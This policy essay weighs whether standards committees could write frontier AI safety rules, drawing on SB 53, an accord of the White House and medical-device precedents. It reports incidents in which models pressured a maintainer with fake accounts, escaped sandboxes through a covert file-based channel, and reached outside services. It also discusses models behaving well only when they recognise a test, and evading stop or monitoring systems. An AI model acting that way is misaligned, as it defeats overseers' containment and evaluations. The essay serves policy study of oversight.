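California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but the law does not name a standard or require conformity with one. "Industry-consensus best practices" is a looser term than "consensus standard", because a few companies could agree on a practice among themselves without the public enquiry, national votes or appeals that ISO requires.

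California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In ISO 14971's terms, the law sets a severity but leaves developers to decide how unlikely such an incident must be before they release a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but the reporting deadlines differ. If a developer lost control of a model and someone died as a result, the developer would normally have 15 days to report it in California, 10 days under the EU Code and 72 hours in New York. A company that operates in all three places will probably design its procedures around the shortest deadline.

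Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The duty starts in 2028. An auditor will need something to compare the company with, and there are several candidates:

- **The developer's own framework.** The auditor can check whether the company did what it promised. This is the most obvious choice, since frontier developers already publish these documents.
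- **The EU Code.** Its deadlines and security list give an auditor much more to check, although it has no legal force in Illinois.
- **A general management standard.** ISO/IEC 42001 already has accredited auditors, but it covers how a company organises its AI work.
- **A private scheme.** Auditors could adapt a commercial certification for AI products to frontier developers.

Auditing companies against their own frameworks can pass a developer that does little and fail one that does far more. A developer that promises only to "consider" biological risks before each release passes if it holds a single meeting on the subject. One that promises four weeks of outside testing fails if it stops after three to meet a launch date. Over time, developers would learn to promise less. A shared minimum would prevent this, but somebody has to write it before 2028.

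### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Meta had earlier refused to sign the EU Code. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

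It describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
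4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. But the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

In December the companies agreed to deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

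The companies themselves seem to be responsible for writing the minimum standards. Mascellino reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and none of the dated commitments assigns that work to an outside body. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The group belongs to a White House task force that adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February, to settle how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force is also awaiting a report from the president's science advisers on cyber risks, biological risks, and "model control and accountability". The companies' standards are due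 before the task force's deadline.

A company also has to hire its auditor a month before the deadline for the minimum standards that the auditor might use. This could work well if the auditor pointed out gaps in the draft. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be checking its own work, which is one of the conflicts that critics of the accord have raised.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves out who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI audits, so stricter qualifications could help it win business, but the objection is sound. Drafters can deal with at least part of it, as the EU Code does by defining an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or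 management dependence on the developer and by setting out what expertise evaluators need. The accord has no definition of independence, though the Code's definition leaves some doubt about whether an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer's fees would qualify.

Another auditor made a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adding that without rules, careful auditors will lose customers to careless ones who charge less. The European notified bodies that certify medical devices face the same pressure, because manufacturers choose and pay them.

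Desai sees some progress in a joint scheme from the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC. It combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests suit AI better than an annual certificate because a developer may release several models in a year. However, the scheme is for agents, and an Illinois auditor would learn little about biological weapons from a test of whether a customer service agent behaves well.

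### What the Forum, the Center and ISO/IEC have produced

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes reports on how its members test for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. Members have also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The reports are useful because they record what developers have learned from their own tests, much of which outsiders cannot see. They are also the most likely source of the "industry-consensus best practices" that SB 53 mentions. But the Forum's members are developers, who also fund it, so its consensus is an agreement among the companies that the practices will govern.

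The US Commerce Department has its own body for testing AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which in 2024 drafted guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models and revised the draft in January 2025. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in September 2025 the Center published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

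The accord lacks tests and minimum standards from a body that does not sell AI models. In principle, the Center could supply them, but its position weakened during 2026. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior Center officials to the White House. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that Center officials had been reporting informally to a White House office at its request, which raised concerns about their independence. Reporting to a White House office could give the Center's findings more weight with developers, but it could also make outsiders wonder whether unwelcome results would be published.

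Other federal work on frontier models is secret. An executive order of June 2026 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified testing process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). The Center for American Progress reports that in early August the administration finished a voluntary framework for the developers of those models but declined to publish it. Secrecy makes sense for some of the content, because a detailed test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack might itself help an attacker. There is less reason to withhold the whole framework, since doing so prevents outside researchers from checking it as they checked the standards for alarm sounds and pulse oximeters.

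It is unclear whether ISO and IEC have started any project specifically on the severe risks of frontier models. Their general committee on AI has worked on a series about testing AI systems, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A common red-teaming method could help frontier developers, and both the EU Code and SB 53 allow them to use such a standard. Under ISO's normal timetable, though, a project that began today could take three years.

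### Speed, openness, independence and precision

The table compares these routes with the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management.

| Route | Who writes the rules | Time taken | What outsiders can see | What is precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | A European committee | 41 months from request to citation | The draft during the enquiry, but not members' employers | Procedures for running the company |
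| EU Code, safety chapter | Nine independent experts | About nine months | Successive drafts and the final text | Reporting deadlines and security measures |
| SB 53 | The California legislature | About nine months | Bills, amendments and votes | Which developers and harms the law covers, and reporting deadlines |
| Accord's minimum standards | Apparently the signatories | Four months from signature to deadline | No commitment to publish in the agreed dates | Not yet known |
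| Federal framework | The administration | About two months from the order | Nothing official | Not public |

The fastest ways to write rules are also the least transparent, but the Code shows that drafters can work quickly in public. Its chairs produced a detailed text in less than a quarter of the time that EN 18286 took, and anyone could read the drafts. They were this fast mainly because nine people could settle arguments that a committee would have had to negotiate. This method depends heavily on who is chosen as chair. The Commission picked well-known experts, but another government could appoint people who shared its views or had ties to a developer, and participants without votes could do little to stop it.

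Drafters who are independent of developers still need the developers' knowledge. The chairs held special workshops for developers, and the AI Office relies on what companies report. The accord's signatories, by contrast, know their models better than anyone, but they also set the minimum they will have to meet. An independent body with its own access to the models would avoid both problems. In the United States, the Center came closest to being such a body before it stopped publishing.

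Frontier AI safety rules may lack a limit on acceptable risk because nobody can yet estimate the chance of a catastrophe well enough to check it against one. The drafters of the EU Code seem to have accepted this, since they allow a developer to express its estimate of a systemic risk as a single word, such as "moderate". This difficulty seems a likelier reason than industry influence or the lack of a democratic mandate. Manufacturers dominated the American group for ISO 14971, which also sets no limit, but the independent academics and policy experts who wrote the Code still left the limit to the developer. California's legislators had a democratic mandate and specified only the size of the harm.

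## Which frontier AI safety requirements a committee could write down

Medical device committees wrote exact rules for some hazards and left others almost entirely to manufacturers. Five conditions explain much of the difference, and they help us judge which frontier AI safety rules a committee could write now.

### Five conditions from the medical cases

- **An agreed hazard.** Everyone accepted that the exposed metal end of an electrode wire could electrocute a patient, so one subclause was enough. The drafters of the failed second edition of IEC 62304 had to cover both ventilators and hospital records, and could not agree on how much risk management the records software needed.
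- **A measure that predicts harm.** The oximeter committee had a precise measure of average error, but it hid the errors that misled doctors treating patients with dark skin.
- **Stable technology.** Oximeters still shine red and infrared light through a finger, so the correction was useful even though it came 21 years after the laboratory study.
- **Authority over acceptable risk.** The ISO 14971 committee had no mandate to decide how many injuries patients should tolerate, and left the limit to manufacturers.
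- **Independent experts.** Outside researchers found the faults in the alarms and oximeters, and FDA staff knew enough to refuse part of ISO 10993-1.

These conditions come from a handful of cases, and a committee can publish a standard without meeting any of them. When it does, it usually produces a process standard or a number that later proves wrong. Some requirements don't need all five conditions. A report form, for example, doesn't need a limit on acceptable risk.

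The table rates eight requirements. A "no" under authority means a committee lacks the mandate and no legislature has yet set a limit. The ratings are judgements, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Requirement | Agreed hazard | Measure that predicts harm | Stable technology | Authority | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report format | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
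| Model documentation | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Security controls | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Containing and halting training runs | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Few |
| Capability test protocols | Yes | Partly | No | Not needed | Few |
| Capability thresholds | Partly | Partly | No | No | Few |
| Claims about unobserved behaviour | Partly | No | No | No | Few |
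| Decision to release or pause | Partly | No | No | No | Few |

### Incident reports, documentation and security

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could attack a simulated computer network. The testers had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The institute found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs.

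The institute treated this as one incident, but another organisation might have counted nine. Researchers who study device recalls have the same trouble with duplicate entries. A committee could write a rule for counting incidents and a standard form for reporting them. The form would cover the model's version, which safeguards were on, whether the model had internet access, whom the incident affected, when someone noticed it and when someone stopped it. It would stay usable for many generations of models because it doesn't depend on how they work. Legislators would still decide which incidents a company must report, but one form could serve all their different deadlines.

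Documentation requirements are nearly as easy to write. Developers usually publish a system card, a long account of test results, with each major model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 for describing how often the model's awareness of being tested shaped a choice, but hardly estimating how its behaviour changed as a result. A committee could require both figures and define them. CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised medical trials, is a precedent. Following it doesn't make a trial good, but it lets readers see what is missing from the report.

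Most AI developers already include security controls in their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 policies include protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while nine include capability thresholds. Security experts also work in every industry, so a committee would not need AI developers to supply them.

Security requirements are harder to write when the intruder may be the model itself. In July 2026, during an internal cyber test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the agents used a shared service for installing software components as a message board by writing files to it, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.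 They also reached the internet through this service. A committee thinking of human intruders might well have left that route off its list.

OpenAI set a rule that a committee could adopt almost as it stands. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), one compromised workload or service must not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. An auditor can check this by taking over a service and seeing what it can reach. A pass holds only against attackers no more capable than those in the test, so the company would have to repeat the test with each new model.

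### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. Model output also stops if the system goes down. It is one of the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026.

This is one of the few frontier AI safeguards with a pass mark similar to a glucose meter's. An auditor could run drills by ordering stops at random moments and timing them. About 300 drills without a late stop would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1 stop in 100 is late, by the same arithmetic used earlier for the heated pad. A company could probably finish these drills within days.

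The figure of 35 seconds is a poor measure of harm, though. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay comes from a cache in the system that checks whether a job still has permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. Nobody has shown that 35 seconds is short enough. The company once set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, and a group that size would do about 97 hours of combined work in 35 seconds. A committee might do better to limit the total work agents can do after a stop order.

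Most of the delay can also come before anyone gives the order. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. The 35 seconds would be less than half a percent of those two and a half hours.

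OpenAI had announced in August that it expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a top-priority alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the September alert had that priority, the job ran for about two hours too long. Yet OpenAI could have met a 35-second limit on the switch throughout that time. A useful clause would measure the time from the model's first forbidden action to the end of its output, so that the limit also covers detection and the human decision. Auditors could test compliance by planting violations without warning the staff on duty.

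Containment is harder to specify because there is no simple instrument for measuring it. A committee can require independent barriers and regular attempts to break them, but a failed attempt shows only that those attackers did not get out in the time they had.

### What a capability test measures

AI models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they help beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without their safety classifiers. For eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

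Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group got further through the individual steps, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If a committee had set a limit on written test scores, it would have measured something real, but the scores would have overstated how much the models helped beginners.

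The trial is a far better measure, but it could not settle the question. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, at the usual significance level, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group. With 39 four-hour sessions per person, such a trial would take about 100,000 hours of participants' time and cover only one generation of models. Developers released two more models while the original trial was running, and its results were published six months after it ended.

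A committee could therefore standardise how to run a test without specifying which test to use. Hong and colleagues used methods that would apply equally well to next year's models. They registered their plan in advance, had a comparison group, kept the people who judged the results from knowing which group each sample came from, and set exact success criteria. In one task, participants had to keep a cell culture going through three transfers, with at least 85% of the cells alive after each of the last two.

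### Thresholds in words and in numbers

A capability threshold adds a pass mark to the test and a decision about what should happen when a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had rated Critical for cyber capability. OpenAI said that Astra, if suitably equipped, can find new flaws in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to exploit them without human direction.

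A committee could set a precise threshold for hacking ability by listing 50 systems and requiring stronger safeguards once a model breaks into ten. But the owners would fix the flaws, the systems would go out of date, and a published list would let developers train their models to pass. Wording such as "many well-protected systems" lasts longer, but two careful assessors could disagree about whether a model meets it. METR found that the developers xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks while most others did not, so a committee has no settled practice to write down.

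People can disagree just as much about what a threshold requires a developer to do. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI's chief executive placed in the High category for cyber risk. OpenAI disputed the allegation. A committee could reduce such disputes by agreeing on vocabulary and on the evidence a company must show at each level, but it would have much more trouble choosing the levels.

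Models can also pass through the levels faster than a committee can revise them. Fortune reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model to reach High for cyber risk. About seven months later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical. Committees normally have up to 36 months to write a standard, about five times as long. Work on the second edition of IEC 62304 restarted in 2014 and is still unfinished, though that case is unusually slow.

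OpenAI has proposed thresholds that all developers would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The company suggested that a measure of how well models predict text could help show when a model has reached a threshold. That measure is easy to compute, but it tracks general ability more closely than danger. The proposal does not specify the threshold.

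### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a glucose meter, which works the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen, an AI model may behave differently in a test because it can sometimes tell that it is being tested. According to cheema, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

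Ordinary statistics can't detect this problem. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real cases, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would see it misbehave in 1% of cases. If they ran 3,000 tests, the margin of error would be only about 0.4 percentage points either way, but the measured rate would still be ten times too low. If the next model were just as bad in real use but recognised 98% of tests, its measured rate would fall to 0.2% and it would look five times safer.

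When AISI replayed the scenario from the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often said that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A committee cannot set a pass mark for good behaviour while experts disagree about why the models' behaviour improved.

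The institute's technical study suggests one rule that a committee could write. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A standard could forbid developers to discount a failure on that ground. The rule would apply only to failures, since a good result remains weak evidence.

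In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. But UK AISI cautions that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when confident of success, which the institute's current methods might not catch.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying only on its behaviour. Anthropic's figure of 43% was obtained this way. According to cheema, an investigator used tools that read this activity, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for how far awareness of the test had shaped what the model did, with scores of 6 or more counted. OpenAI's monitoring also begins with detectors that read internal activity, but they only pass possible problems on to more elaborate automated checks. For now,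 a committee could require developers to report what such tools find and how they score it, but it has no basis for setting a limit on the results.

### Who decides to release or pause

In August 2026 two leading developers reached opposite decisions about whether to slow down. OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Days earlier, Anthropic had cited a 186-page risk report to argue that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both may have been right, since their models differed and OpenAI had just had a serious security incident.

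No general text could have told either company what to do, but a committee could still specify how a company reaches the decision. It could require the company to name the person responsible, record the evidence and any dissent, and state what finding would reverse the decision. OpenAI's framework already covers some of this. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, company leaders approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. Two companies could follow the same procedure and still decide differently, as the two ventilator makers did under ISO 14971.

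### The case for frontier standards

Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the main early argument for using existing standards bodies to govern AI. These bodies already have members in most countries, and their cybersecurity standards had spread to nearly 160 countries. They know how to turn expert agreement into a text that companies will pay to follow and that regulators or large customers can then enforce. Cihon thought AI researchers should join the committees early, because existing projects focused mostly on market efficiency and ethics and might overlook the safety of advanced systems.

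The history of medical device standards supports much of this. ISO 14971 spread around the world, and regulators with different laws accept it. That history gives weaker support to the idea that experts who join early can shape the result, since one of the faults in the oximeter standard was in the published literature for years before the committee acted.

Competition has since strengthened the argument. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. A developer that pays this while its rivals do not is at a disadvantage, which a shared requirement would remove. A shared text would also help the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028.

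Kristina Fort, in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024), proposes government AI safety institutes as a source of independent experts. They employ technical staff, work across borders and can bring companies and academics together. The UK institute's work on Mythos 5 suggests what they could contribute, since few other outsiders could have replayed the attack or compared models from several developers.

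### The case against

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected on democratic grounds that the proposed law would leave choices about values to private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights, and that the European Parliament could not veto the resulting standards. They were writing about uses such as recruitment. The hazards of frontier models are less divisive in one respect, because hardly anyone disputes that an engineered epidemic would be terrible. But people disagree about how large a chance of one to accept in exchange for cheaper medicines or faster research, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

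Immature measurement is another reason for caution. If a harmonised standard had set a pass mark for written biology tests in 2025, a developer could have gained or lost the presumption of conformity based on a score that did not predict what beginners could do. The 2017 oximeter standard did similar harm by letting companies present a biased device as accurate.

Developers also control much of the expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, describes its members' safeguards and documents the limits of each approach, which helps drafters. But outsiders can check little of this, and nearly everything public about how OpenAI stops its models comes from OpenAI. The Forum also helped fund the biology trial and had a representative on its advisory board. There is no sign that this biased the trial, since the funders had no authority over its design and the result was not favorable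 to the models. But the Forum's funding does suggest that few people pay for such work.

Safety institutes can fill the gap only if developers let them test new models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not give the UK institute access to test their new models. An institute without access soon knows only about old models, so its experts on a committee would have to rely on developers' claims about new ones.

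OpenAI backs both mandatory national rules based on capability and a California bill on standards for AI auditors, and it plans to develop industry-led standards "with or without government support". This support is hard to interpret, because a company that expects rules has good reason to want to write them. The device makers' association took a similar position on performance standards in the 1980s.

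### Four replies to the objections

#### Process standards first

Supporters can answer that a committee should begin with procedures, which need no mature measurements. Research on workplace safety offers some support, because certification under a management standard reduced injuries. A process standard would probably help most with developers that now do little. The leading companies have already adopted many of these procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, draws on ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. OpenAI also had monitors, alerts and a 30-minute rule in September 2026, but its agent still sent questions to an outside chatbot for some time before anyone stopped it. A process standard is a reasonable first step, as long as regulators don't accept the certificate as an answer to questions about the model.

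#### Standardised safety cases

A safety case lets each developer argue from its own evidence, so a committee would not have to choose one test for everyone. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models grow.

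A committee could supply a template, as AAMI did with TIR38. If the top claim were that a training run cannot reach the internet, one claim beneath it would be that the network settings block all outgoing queries, with a recent attack test as evidence. A developer that had to fill in that line might have found the fault behind the September incident beforehand. Timing also matters. Many pump makers wrote their safety cases after they had finished the device. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing the risk work before the final training run.

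The template would be much weaker for a claim that a model behaves well when nobody is watching. The developer could fill in every box, but the evidence for the claim would come from tests that the model may have recognised as tests. Someone also has to read the case and be able to reject it. FDA reviewers do this for pumps, but few governments have people who could do it for a frontier training run.

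#### Short-lived specifications

If AI changes too fast for standards to keep up, a committee could write standards that expire. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* suggests agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities grow. A specification might lapse after a year unless the committee renews it. This would at least prevent an obsolete test from giving companies legal protection for a decade.

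The normal ISO process cannot keep that pace, because its ballots and comment periods alone take 38 weeks. A committee would need a lighter procedure, such as the one AAMI used for its first report on machine learning, and would give up some of the votes and consultation that make a standard a consensus. Even the EU Code of Practice, which required no vote, took nine months. Expiry dates best suit the parts that age quickly, such as lists of tests and attackers. A committee could put these in an annex with an expiry date and keep the report form and the stop-time method in a text without one.

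#### Thresholds set by governments

The remaining reply is that legislators should decide how much risk is acceptable and a committee should write the tests. This answers the democratic objection better than the other replies, but it depends on what kind of limit legislators choose. Suppose they required the chance of a catastrophe to stay below 1 in 10,000 in each year of a model's use. Showing this by experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 years of use without a catastrophe. Legislators would have to limit something that people can measure sooner.

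Legislators could require strong safeguards for any model that at least doubles beginners' success at a typical laboratory task. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold increase, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of 2025 would therefore not have needed the safeguards if the law required them only after a trial had shown a doubling, but would have needed them if it required them until a trial had ruled a doubling out. Legislators would have to decide whether the developer or the public bears this uncertainty, as well as setting the threshold. The computing threshold in the EU's AI Act settles neither question, because it only determines which models the rules cover.
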